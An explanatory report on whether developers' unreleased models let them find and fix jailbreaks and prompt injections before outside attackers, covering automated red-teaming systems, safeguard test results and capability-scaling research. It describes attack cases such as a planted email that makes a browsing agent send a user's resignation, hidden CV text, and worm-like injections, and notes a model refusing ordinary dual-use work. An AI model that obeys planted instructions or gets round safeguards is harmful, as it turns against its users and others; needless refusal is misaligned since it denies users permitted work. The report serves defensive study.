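# The lead of AI developers' internal models over the models attackers can use

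## The argument that developers can stay ahead, and its three parts

AI developers usually use a new model within the company for a while before releasing it. During that time, when it is called an internal model, the developer can use it to attack the protections around the upcoming product and then fix the weaknesses it finds. This gives the developer a head start over outside attackers, who have models that anyone can download, which are some months behind the best ones, and, from launch day, the product itself. How much the head start improves safety depends on how long it is, how much a better model helps an attack, and whether the fixes hold.

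### Safeguards and the attacks on them

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop misuse or hijacking of a model. Developers build some safeguards into the model itself by filtering dangerous material out of its training data and training it to decline harmful requests (refusal training). Other safeguards operate while people use the model. A classifier is a separate AI system that reads requests or outputs and blocks those it flags as dangerous. Developers also monitor accounts for signs of malicious use and ban the offenders. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an expert review that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, describes such measures as useful but imperfect. Developers therefore combine them, so that if a request gets past one safeguard, another may still stop it.

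A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block. The attacker is the user, who wants help the model would normally decline to give, such as with a weapon or a break-in. The user looks for a form of the request that the model will answer, and sometimes rewording it or splitting the task into harmless-looking steps is enough. If the jailbreak works, the user gets the help they wanted and the harm falls on other people.

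A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a whole class of harmful requests, so one discovery can serve many people and purposes. Narrower jailbreaks can also have large consequences. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, an alleged narrow jailbreak for hacking tasks led the US government to shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 days after its launch.

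In prompt injection, the victim is the user of an AI agent. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as browsing or sending email, with little supervision. The attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, to turn it against its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score job applications. One candidate puts invisible text in a CV telling the model to approve it. The candidate can do this without access to the recruiter's system, because the model will read the CV.

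*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a more drastic case that OpenAI found while testing its own web-browsing agent. The attack was an email planted in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed its instructions and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. The programmer Willison (2024) complained of constantly seeing "prompt injection" used to mean jailbreaking. The difference matters for defence because a developer can monitor a jailbreaker's account and close it, but in a prompt injection the account belongs to the victim, and the attacker may not have one.

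### Closed and open-weight models

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and people can use the model only through the developer's service. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them and modify them, so the developer can no longer monitor or withdraw the model.

Open weights let hospitals and firms keep sensitive data on their own machines and let researchers study the model directly, but publishing the weights removes most safeguards. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the hacking abilities of both open-weight and closed models. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that monitoring, classifiers and bans are lost on publication because they all require control over access. Refusal training remains in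 the downloaded copy, but anyone who has the weights can often undo it easily.

This makes an open-weight model convenient for attacking other models, because the attacker can make it comply and nobody is monitoring its use. Bengio and colleagues add that malicious actors may be able to study an open-weight model to find flaws that similar closed models share, which would be harder to do under a closed provider's monitoring.

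The host of a closed model can also repair it for every user at once, while the maker of an open-weight model can publish a better version but cannot make anyone adopt it. The argument that developers can stay ahead therefore applies mainly to the safeguards of closed models. Open-weight models matter to it chiefly as tools for attackers.

### Why AI systems do the attacking

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws before someone hostile does. Human experts still do much of it, but they are slow. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which presents an attack model the company keeps in-house, gives another reason to automate the work: human exercises yield good examples of attacks, but not enough of them, or enough variety, to train a more resistant model.

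In automated red-teaming, an AI system searches for attacks on a model so that the developer can defend against them. The task suits a machine because an attacking model can send an input, look at the response, change the input and try again as often as the computing budget allows. OpenAI was already optimistic in its earlier post *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* that more powerful AI could find model mistakes on a larger scale. It later trained an attacker against its browsing agent using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts so that the model makes more like them. OpenAI expects such attackers to improve as their underlying models improve.

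Outsiders can also automate the search for jailbreaks, using whatever models they have. The developer's head start matters because, when models do the searching, the side with the better model may have the better automated attacker. An unreleased model would be of little help if only people searched.

### The argument

OpenAI's version of the argument appears in its account of the browsing agent. The company wants to use its access to its own models, its knowledge of its defences and its computing power "to stay ahead of external attackers", as OpenAI puts it, by finding flaws earlier and shipping repairs faster. In general form, the argument has three premises:

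1. The developer has a stronger model before attackers do.
2. A stronger model finds attacks that weaker models would find only later.
3. The developer can fix the attacks it finds before release.

If all three hold, released safeguards have already faced worse than attackers can bring.

Premise 1 is about timing. Barring theft, nobody outside the company has its unreleased model, so the company trivially has a model that attackers lack. But the premise also requires that model to be stronger than everything attackers can get, and a rival may already have released one just as good. The sections "How far internal models run ahead of released ones" and "How far open-weight models trail closed ones" make this comparison.

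Premise 2 requires the stronger model to find the particular attacks that outsiders would find, and finding more attacks than they do doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the developer's model finds a hundred weak points and the outsiders' model would find ten. The developer can close all ten in time if they are among the hundred, but if even one is not, the outsiders get in, however many others the developer has closed. This is a serious worry because the space of possible attacks is so large. David C warns that there are endless ways to rephrase an injection so that it avoids a filter for known phrases. "How much a stronger attacking model helps" tests this premise.

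Premise 3 concerns the repairs, and "How developers attack their own safeguards before release" tests it. A common repair is adversarial training, in which developers construct attacks and train the model to handle them properly. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers need specific examples of failure to train against, and they call the result a game of "cat and mouse" in which developers patch the failures they know about while adversaries look for new ones. Training on one example may or may not protect against similar ones, and how well the premise holds depends largely on how far that protection extends.

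David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, because a language model does not separate instructions from data. He compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in the site's database. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database can keep commands and data strictly apart. A language model takes in one stream of text and predicts what comes next, so an instruction from the user and an instruction buried in a CV reach it in the same form. He therefore advises designers to limit what a model can do if an injection succeeds. OpenAI also thinks it unlikely that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection.

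That rules out the strongest reading of premise 3, at least for prompt injection. It leaves the weaker claim that, after the developer's search and repair, the remaining attacks are rarer and take more effort to find. OpenAI states a similar aim, hoping to make attacks "increasingly difficult and costly". The weaker claim is still useful, but it means that a released safeguard should be judged by how much work it takes to break.

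The developer also has advantages that do not depend on a stronger model. OpenAI's attacker could rehearse each attack in a simulator before committing to it, and could read the target agent's full reasoning, which the company does not show to users. OpenAI calls this access an "asymmetric advantage". An outsider with an equally capable model would still lack it, so the developer could keep part of its advantage even if outsiders' models caught up.

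### Two objections

One objection is that open-weight models are only months behind. Attackers will soon have a model roughly as capable as the one the developer tested with, without any safeguards, and a product may stay in use for longer than the lead lasts. The objection bears on premise 1, because it makes the lead short, and on premise 2, because a weaker model may already be good enough. A September 2026 episode of CyberScoop's podcast, *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, covers jailbreaks that were first found on small open-weight models and then transferred directly to frontier systems, the most capable models available. If that happens often, the gap between the best open-weight model and the best closed one matters less than it seems.

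Supporters of the argument can answer that a lead of months helps if the developer uses it well. AISI takes this view of hacking in general, treating the gap as time in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare. The developer of a closed model can also keep changing its safeguards after launch, so the original safeguards don't have to withstand next year's attackers. "How long safeguards have to hold" discusses whether the available time is enough.

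The other objection is that as soon as a new model is released to the public, attackers can try to use it against its own safeguards, even if its weights are not open. If they get its help, their attacking model is exactly as strong as the target, and the developer loses whatever lead it had from holding that model back.

The developer still has some protection here, because attackers must get help from a model that has safeguards, on a service whose owner can watch them and close their accounts. But blocking everyone who probes a model for flaws would also block many legitimate safety researchers, and Bengio and colleagues note that enforcement against suspicious users can hinder such research. "Using released models against their own safeguards" examines how far attackers get.

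### Internal lead and open-weight lag

The two objections concern different periods. The internal lead is the time between a developer having a capability in-house and releasing it, where "capability" means some fixed level of skill at finding attacks. The open-weight lag is the time between a capability's first release in a closed model and its first appearance in an open-weight model. The round numbers below are invented.

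| Month | Event | Who can use a model this capable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer has the capability in-house | The developer only |
| 4 | The developer releases it in a closed model | Also the public, through a service with safeguards |
| 12 | An open-weight model reaches the same level | Anyone, without monitoring |

The internal lead is four months and the open-weight lag is eight. Together they make twelve, which is the developer's total lead over attackers limited to open weights:

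(release − in-house) + (open-weight − release) = open-weight − in-house

The release date doesn't change the sum of the internal lead and the open-weight lag. If the developer waits until month 6 and the open-weight model still arrives in month 12, the lead grows to six months and the lag shrinks to six. Waiting does give the developer two more months for repairs, and it keeps the model away from people who would use it to attack itself.

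Adding the internal lead to the open-weight lag gives the total lead only for the developer that releases the capability first. Suppose a rival releases an equally capable closed model in month 1 and an open-weight model follows in month 9. The open-weight lag is again eight months and the original developer's internal lead is still four, but its total lead is nine months, not twelve, because the sum counts the time from month 1 to month 4 twice.

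How long the advantage lasts after launch depends on the attacker. Suppose the developer in the original example tested its product with the same model that it released in month 4. Attackers limited to open weights need another eight months to match that model, but attackers who can get help from the released model can match it immediately. To stay ahead of the second group, the developer needs a stronger unreleased model. If it has one by month 3, tests the product with it, and doesn't release it until month 7, the product launches with safeguards tested against a model that the public can't use for another three months. After month 7 the developer needs a newer model again, so it keeps its lead only while it has a stronger model that it hasn't released. "What lengthens and shortens the lead" returns to premise 1 and covers what changes these dates.

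## How developers attack their own safeguards before release

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of how they attack their own safeguards and repair the weaknesses they find. In one test, only one attack in 2,000 succeeded against an OpenAI model. Such failure rates vary with which model attacked, what counted as an attempt and whether the target had already been trained against that attacker. The argument for staying ahead also depends on the attacking model being stronger than anything outsiders have, but in the two best-documented cases, the developers built the attacker from a model no newer than those the public could already use.

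### From attack to repair

Developers first choose an attacking model. A released model may refuse to write attacks, so developers often use a helpful-only model, a version that follows instructions without the usual refusal training. They can also train a model specifically to attack.

The attacker then needs a target and a goal, such as making an email agent send private data to a stranger. The developer also has to limit what the attacker may change, because a model rewarded for success will otherwise learn to succeed by altering things no outsider could reach. In the project behind its attack model GPT-Red, OpenAI let the attacker edit a single search result, email or web page, or a few unimportant files. The attacker was not allowed to edit privileged files, such as the user's standing instructions to the agent, and it received no reward for an attack that broke the rules.

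Next, the developer runs the attack and checks whether it worked. Sometimes a simple program can do the check, such as by testing whether the target revealed a secret number. Jailbreaks are harder to score because the output is free text, so OpenAI used a rubric that measures how close the answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. Rewarding an attacker for success can lead it to repeat similar attacks. OpenAI noted that automated red-teamers had often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that did not work. Repetition makes the search for weaknesses less effective. It also makes the repair less effective, because a target that trains on a thousand versions of one trick may learn to resist only that trick.

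Developers use the successful attacks as training data, either for the model itself or for the classifiers around it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, the company trained the classifiers that block hacking requests on harmful exchanges it had altered to resemble the jailbreaks it feared most. It then repeatedly added attacks from its automated red-teamers to this data.

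Finally, the developer tests the repaired system, preferably with attacks it kept out of training. It also has to check that the system still does legitimate work, since a model could resist every attack by refusing all requests. OpenAI reports that training GPT-5.6 this way left its general abilities intact, and attributes the gain to better resistance rather than more refusals of legitimate requests.

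### Advantages besides a stronger model

In December 2025 OpenAI described using planted instructions to attack the agent in its Atlas browser, drawing on its inside ("white-box") access, its knowledge of its defences and its computing power. The inside access included the agent's hidden reasoning. When an attack failed, the internal attacker could therefore tell whether the agent had detected the planted instruction and rejected it or had passed over it, two failures that call for different changes to the attack. An outsider may learn only that the attack failed.

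Knowing how the defences work helps developers most when they repair them. OpenAI used records of successful attacks to retrain its agent and to improve the safeguards around it, including its monitoring and the safety instructions it gives the model. An outsider who found the same attack would have trouble telling which of these defences had failed.

Computing power matters because the attacker needed a great many attempts to learn. It had to steer the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps, and it got only rare, late feedback on whether it was succeeding. Computing power is probably the least exclusive of the three advantages, since other rich organisations can buy it too.

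The attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. OpenAI then retrained the agent and shipped the new version to all Atlas users. Because Atlas was already on the market, however, OpenAI could say only that it had found these attacks before seeing anyone use them. It could not rule out that others had them too.

### GPT-Red

GPT-Red, which OpenAI presented in July 2026, applies the same idea on a much larger scale. It learns by self-play, meaning that the attacking model and a varied group of target models train against each other. Each round goes as follows:

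1. The training program picks a task, a target and a place where an outsider could plant text, and gives GPT-Red a goal.
2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the target, revises it as often as it likes within its budget, and submits a final version.
3. The program throws out invalid attacks and runs the target on its task with the final attack in place.
4. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack succeeds. The target earns one if it resists and completes its original task.
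5. The program updates both models in the direction of whatever earned them rewards.

In smaller trials of the method, OpenAI saw the attacker's success rate dip each time the target learned to resist a strategy, after which the attacker moved on to new ones. Targets trained against this changing attacker ended up more robust than targets trained against a fixed one. With only one target, attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When an early version of GPT-Red trained against nine targets, it tailored its attacks to each, and attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others.

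OpenAI used roughly as much computing power to train GPT-Red as it used for the reinforcement learning of its recent production models, and calls this the largest documented safety training run. GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. By the time OpenAI described the project, the public could also use GPT-5.5, but without GPT-Red's extra training.

OpenAI's comparisons give some idea of how much that training helped. The company rebuilt the scenarios of a public prompt-injection competition from late 2025, in which people tried to hijack AI agents, and had GPT-Red attack the same target, GPT-5.1. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, against 13% for the human red-teamers. Ordinary GPT-5.5, simply prompted to attack, did about as well as the humans when it couldn't test its attacks first. It did much better when it could test drafts on the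 target, and GPT-Red did better still. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 share the same starting point, so much of the gain came from practice on the target and specialised training rather than from a more capable underlying model. "How much a stronger attacking model helps" covers the effect of capability itself.

The 84% needs careful interpretation because GPT-5.1 was an old target by July and OpenAI had not trained it against attackers of this kind. The scenarios were also fixed in advance, which removed a possible human advantage. OpenAI concedes that humans might find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

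In another test, GPT-Red and ordinary GPT-5.5 each made three runs at ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent. They progressed similarly on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red solved harder ones. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. This is a small case, but it shows that an attack practised in simulation can work on a real system whose exact design the attacker does not know.

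OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6. The main result is for direct prompt injections, OpenAI's term for messages in which the user tries to override the application developer's instructions. (OpenAI calls instructions hidden in an email or web page indirect injections.) GPT-5.6 Sol, the version on sale, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. On OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark, it fails a sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier. An early version of GPT-Red also found a class of direct injection that worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time but works on GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time.

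OpenAI keeps GPT-Red in-house and separate from the models it deploys. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* says the company considers it too dangerous to share with anyone else. Keeping it in-house can also prolong OpenAI's advantage, because outsiders can't start using a specialised attacker that is never released. Its value falls only as outsiders train their own attackers. OpenAI has published an outline of the method but not the model, and outsiders would have to fund the training themselves.

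### Tests of Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5 plus safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Anthropic gives Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. For hacking, a small detector called a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity. It passes anything suspicious to a classifier, which helps decide whether to block the conversation.

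To test these safeguards, Anthropic built an automated red-teaming agent that tried to get Fable 5 to complete short hacking tasks. The agent had up to 400 turns per run and could rewind the conversation whenever a safeguard blocked it. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports that the agent succeeded 5.4% of the time on Fable 5, compared with 56.6% on Claude Opus 4.8, previously Anthropic's best model on general sale. Anthropic says the agent completed 73% of the tasks on the older Opus 4.7.

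The attacker was a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7, which was older and less capable than the model it attacked. Anthropic had much stronger models in-house, including Mythos 5 itself. Using the weaker model is defensible because outsiders did not have Mythos 5 without safeguards, and an attacker at the level of Opus 4.7 may be closer to what they could use. But the argument for staying ahead depends on testing safeguards against stronger attackers than outsiders have, and this test shows only that the safeguards held against a modest attacker given favorable conditions.

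Part of the fall from 56.6% to 5.4% also comes from how much Anthropic chose to block. It designed Fable 5's classifiers to block "dual-use" work, which could serve attackers or defenders, and recommends Opus 4.8 to verified users who need to do such work. Blocking more requests of every kind blocks more attacks. SC Media quotes Anthropic's admission that the restrictions were stricter than ideal, and a researcher at IBM complained that Fable 5 refused even to read a blog post. The low figure is still useful to a public that wants hacking tools kept from criminals, but it reflects how broadly the safeguards block requests as well as how hard they are to trick.

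The test tasks were mostly simple, sometimes just encrypting files on a remote machine. Anthropic finds this reassuring because it had not yet seen a jailbreak succeed on complex, realistic tasks in its production system. That is a fair reading of the remaining 5.4%, but tests on easy tasks are also little evidence of how well the safeguards would hold up against an attacker willing to spend weeks on one hard task.

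Outside testers had more mixed results. A public bug bounty paid people for jailbreaks of Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. About 100,000 attempts produced no universal jailbreak and two that worked for a single task. Anthropic notes that participants could not rewind a blocked conversation or automate their attacks heavily. Red-teamers from AISI, who could combine manual and automated methods, got Fable 5 to answer individual hacking questions within a few hours. About two days later, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but not reliably a whole one. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, got Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser, using an approach that took five days to adapt to the launch version. Anthropic had said it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, not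 to be unbreakable. People reported jailbreaks after the release, and Anthropic later redeployed the model with a draft scale for rating jailbreak severity.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's set of hacking jailbreaks, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%, about a fifth of the earlier share. These figures measure only the model's own refusals. OpenAI also runs classifiers and monitoring around the model, so a jailbreak that gets past the refusal training may still fail. But if the set consists largely of jailbreaks that people found on earlier models, it favours Astra, because OpenAI could train Astra against them.

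OpenAI also ran regression tests, which check that known jailbreaks still fail, and attacked Astra with its latest internal attackers. These attacks were still under way on 1 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release two days later, says the company used the new rounds to validate the improvements. Two days is too short for much retraining of a large model, so classifiers or updates after launch would have had to address any weaknesses found late. But OpenAI had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections.

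### How a small failure rate adds up

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For direct prompt injections against GPT-5.6 Sol, *p* is 0.0005. OpenAI's equivalent figure is higher for indirect injections, which matter more to people who let an agent read their email. In the competition scenarios, just under 4% of GPT-Red's attempts on GPT-5.6 succeeded, which is rounded up to 4% in the table.

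| Independent attempts | Chance of at least one success at 0.05% | Chance of at least one success at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 34% |
| 100 | 5% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 39% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 99% | over 99.9% |

An automated attacker can easily make 10,000 attempts if nobody stops it. If a safeguard fails 0.05% of the time, about five of those attempts would succeed, so that rate would only slow a persistent attacker. Keeping one out would take a much lower failure rate or a limit on attempts. Even a success rate of 0.002% let two people through in Anthropic's bug bounty, because there were 100,000 attempts.

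The arithmetic assumes that attempts are independent, which they may not be, and the resulting error could go in either direction. The 0.05% figure is an average over many attempts in many test environments. The average would be the same if every attack succeeded in one environment out of 2,000 and none succeeded in the others. An attacker limited to one randomly chosen environment would then have a 0.05% chance of success, however many times they tried. An attacker who could try 1,000 different environments would have a 50% chance of finding the vulnerable one, and would succeed every time after that. Variants of a single idea also tend to fail together, so 1,000 of them may be worth only a few independent attempts.

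But an attacker who studies each failure can improve the next attempt, and the chance of success then rises faster than the formula predicts. OpenAI tested this with a fixed attacking model. For the same number of queries, the model succeeded more often when it could refine its attacks in sequence than when it made separate attempts, and the difference grew with the number of queries.

What counts as one attempt also varies. GPT-Red may test many drafts on the target before making one attempt, so 1,000 of its attempts can involve far more than 1,000 queries. Outsiders can also test drafts on a public product, but the developer can notice and close their accounts. Anthropic's 5.4% applies to whole runs of up to 400 turns with rewinding, so it already includes much of the repetition. Using it in the formula as the chance for a single message would greatly exaggerate the danger.

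For indirect injections, the attacker can also spread the attempts across victims. If 1,000 people receive the same hostile email and each person's agent has a 4% chance of obeying it, about 40 agents will obey it. OpenAI tested the model without the safeguards that surround it in its products, so the real rate should be lower. But even a low rate can be attractive to an attacker who sends email in bulk.

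### Training against one attacker

OpenAI measured GPT-5.6's 0.05% rate against GPT-Red, the same attacker that had supplied the model's training examples. It guarded against simple memorisation by using environments kept out of training. But GPT-Red's attacks may share patterns across all environments, and a target could learn to recognise those patterns without becoming much harder for anyone else to attack. OpenAI gives a similar warning about older methods, in which models overfit to the attacks in a limited dataset and stay vulnerable to adversaries who adapt. Its answer is a more varied attacker, which should reduce the problem but cannot remove it, because GPT-Red is still one model with one training history.

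The order of training also affects how well a test predicts what outsiders will achieve. OpenAI trained GPT-Red against its models up to GPT-5.5, then stopped and used the finished attacker to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red could still adjust its drafts during a test, but it had not trained against GPT-5.6. In the self-play trials, the attacker's success rate dipped at this point in the cycle, when the target had adapted and the attacker had not yet found something new. The success rate after another long round of training the attacker against a fixed GPT-5.6 would be a better guide to what outsiders will achieve. OpenAI expects such rounds to produce stronger attackers, since it hopes that the next version of GPT-Red will learn more from each more robust model.

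Results on less familiar material are weaker. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held back whole datasets and the entire field of agentic coding, in which the model works on software with many tools. On these tests GPT-5.6 resisted between about 50% and 89% of attacks. These numbers are pessimistic, because OpenAI picked the attacks for their strength and some of the shortfall comes from grading errors and ambiguous cases, but they are still far below 99.95%.

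The best evidence that the training carries over to other attackers comes from replaying the human attacks from the 2025 competition. After OpenAI corrected one grading mistake, the results showed that GPT-5.6 had resisted all of them. But the attackers were targeting older models, so the replay is a poor test of how well GPT-5.6 resists new attacks. A more useful experiment would be to have the same people attack GPT-5.6 directly.

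Anthropic's results with Fable 5 raise the same concern. The company built its Opus 4.7 agent to help improve the classifiers, and trained the classifiers on attacks from its automated red-teamers. If the agent that supplied training examples also ran the final test, the 5.4% figure partly measures how well the classifiers had learned that agent's methods. AISI's progress within hours, with its own methods, fits this explanation. However, AISI mostly sought answers and partial steps, which are easier to get than completed tasks.

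In November 2026 Anthropic presented Anvil, a system that uses its Claude models to search for jailbreaks. *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) explains that Anvil also uses them to design better safeguards. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, states that in biology Anvil found more serious jailbreaks than human testers in 23 of 24 tests and equalled them in the other. This took under 48 hours, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026). In an earlier bug bounty on the biology classifiers, people had spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a serious jailbreak for only one question in eight. 智东西 also reports that in another test, Anvil needed 435 requests to find a first substantial leak of a model's reasoning, where human experts had needed about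 102,200.

On hacking tasks, Anvil got past the safeguards in all 24 combinations of task and model that Anthropic tried, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours each. Unless those tasks or models were much easier than the ones in the June test, the contrast suggests that the June figure of 5.4% was low in large part because the attacker was limited. Since the developer found these weaknesses itself, it can train against them. But safeguards that had passed the previous round of testing were released with weaknesses that a better search could find within a few hours.

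Sometimes a developer has not thought to test for a particular attacker's goal. In September 2026, Cross reported in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that GPT-Red had found injections that spread between simulated agents like a computer worm. OpenAI saw no effect outside the simulation and plans to train future models against these injections. Models already on sale will have to rely on any protection their earlier training gives and on the safeguards around them.

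## How much a stronger attacking model helps

GPT-Red and Anvil both did better than human attackers, but each combined a capable model with a new method and a large budget, so their results don't show how much the model's capability contributed. To measure that, researchers have to change only the attacking model. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) did this and found that more capable models are better attackers, and that attacks fail much more often once the target is more capable than the attacker. A lead of a few months should therefore help a developer find weaknesses. But the target's safety training can matter far more than a lead of that size, and attackers with weaker models can make up some of the difference with better methods and more attempts.

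### An experiment with 600 pairs of models

Panfilov and colleagues used 22 open-weight models as attackers, ranging from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to one with 72 billion. They first retrained the attackers to remove their refusals. The 29 targets were the same models with their refusals intact, plus closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers tested more than 600 of the possible attacker-target pairs.

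Against each target, the attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests from a public test set. Three of the four attack methods let the attacker revise its approach based on the target's earlier answers. A separate model judged every answer. The attack success rate here is the share of the 50 requests for which at least one attempt worked. When several methods had been run with the same attacker and target, the researchers used the best result.

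The researchers measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in subjects from physics to law, scored from 0 to 1. An attacker's average success across the targets rose almost in a straight line with its score. The best result that any attacker achieved against a target fell gradually as the target's score approached 0.62, the strongest attacker's score, and rapidly above it. Four early Llama models were exceptions and resisted attacks far better than expected from their scores.

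The researchers repeated one of the attacks with a second set of requests, about catastrophic harms. All the attackers succeeded more often on these, but success still rose with the attacker's capability.

### The capability-gap curve

The simplest measure of a capability gap would be the attacker's score minus the target's. That would treat a rise from 0.20 to 0.30 as equal to a rise from 0.89 to 0.99, although the second probably reflects a larger gain in ability. Panfilov and colleagues therefore convert each score *p* to a logit, which stretches the scale near 0 and 1:

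logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

capability gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

The gap is zero when the two models score the same and negative when the attacker is weaker. For each target, the researchers then fitted a straight line through the results of all its attackers:

logit(attack success rate) = *k* × gap + *b*

Here *k* measures how quickly success rises with the gap, and *b* sets the success rate when attacker and target are equally capable. Converted back to ordinary percentages, the line becomes an S-shaped curve. The median line across targets, which leaves out the exceptional Llama models, has *k* = 1.5 and *b* = 0.7. (The paper prints *b* as −0.7 because its formula for the curve subtracts it.)

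Take an attacker that scores 0.70 and a target that scores 0.85. Their logits are about 0.85 and 1.73, so the gap is −0.89. The line gives 1.5 × (−0.89) + 0.7 = −0.63, which corresponds to a success rate of 35%. The attacker should get a harmful answer to about 17 of the 50 requests. Other attackers would do as follows against the same target:

| Attacker's score | Capability gap | Predicted success |
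|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −1.33 | 22% |
| 0.70 | −0.89 | 35% |
| 0.80 | −0.35 | 54% |
| 0.85 | 0 | 67% |
| 0.90 | 0.46 | 80% |

If a developer attacks its product with a model that scores 0.90 while outsiders have one that scores 0.70, the developer should succeed on more than twice as many requests, which supports the idea that a capability lead helps in attacking. But the curve has no cutoff below which attacks stop working, so an attacker with a clearly weaker model still succeeds on a third of the requests.

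### The target's safety training

Individual targets can differ widely from the median line. The table below applies the researchers' fits for individual targets to the same gap of −0.89. R² is the share of the variation in results that a fit explains, so a value near 1 means the capability gap predicts success well.

| Target | *k* | *b* | Predicted success at a gap of −0.89 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
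| Llama 2 70B | 0.97 | −2.94 | 2% | 0.39 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.38 | 0.09 | 24% | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.54 | 1.23 | 47% | 0.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.05 | 2.83 | 73% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.18 | 0.30 | 32% | 0.31 |
| o3 | 1.01 | 0.73 | 46% | 0.29 |

The first four models are about the same size, yet predicted success ranges from 2% to 73%. On the median line, an attacker would need to improve from random guessing on MMLU-Pro to a score of about 0.75 to produce a change that large. Panfilov and colleagues attribute most of the remaining differences between targets to how much safety training each developer did. Across the three Llama models, each new model scored higher on MMLU-Pro than the one before it but was easier to attack at a given gap.

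The researchers also found that a curve fitted only to the Qwen models came close to the actual success rates against closed reasoning models from OpenAI and Google. This is the best evidence that the pattern extends to leading models. But the R² values for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 were low, so for either target alone, the gap was a poor guide to which attackers would do well.

The study could also hardly test this, because every attacker was much weaker than these targets. Against a target that scores 0.85, the strongest attacker had a gap of about −1.25. For a target at that level, the example of the 0.70 attacker already extends the line beyond the data. Predictions for an attacker that matches or exceeds the target, such as an internal model that a developer uses to test its product, extend it much further.

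### Limits of the curve

All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and MMLU-Pro has since become too easy to separate the leading ones. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the tests on which frontier models already score above 90%. The logit scale makes this worse, because a difference of two percentage points around 0.90 changes the gap by 0.22, nearly three times as much as it would around 0.50. A few badly worded questions could therefore look like a real lead. Panfilov and colleagues also tried other definitions of the gap, and one based on the ratio of the scores fitted slightly better. They preferred the logit version because they expect it to work better for future models near the top of the scale, but they had no attackers in that range to test it on.

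The attacks imitate human persuasion, and an attacker's success correlated more strongly with its scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy than with its scores in science and engineering. A model with a large lead in coding or mathematics may therefore have a smaller lead in this kind of attack. The study measured general models following written instructions, and Panfilov and colleagues warn that their curve may not capture a weaker model specially trained to attack. GPT-Red's advantage over a prompted GPT-5.5 suggests that such training can make a large difference.

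A better attack method can also make up for a weaker model. When the researchers compared their attack methods, the stronger ones had about the same slope but worked at a larger capability disadvantage. Inventing a better method can therefore help as much as getting a better model, and both sides can use published methods.

The researchers used the median line to forecast how well human red-teamers will do against future models. They assumed that a human attacker is equivalent to a model that scores 0.898 on MMLU-Pro. On that line, the human would succeed on about 80% of requests against a target that scores 0.85, 39% against one at 0.95 and 5% against one at 0.99. It seems plausible that human attackers will succeed less often against more capable models, but an exam score is a weak measure of a person's skill at attacking. As the researchers acknowledge, people who find an attack that works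 on one request reuse it on others. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied, human participants broke all 13 models, including some of the most capable then available.

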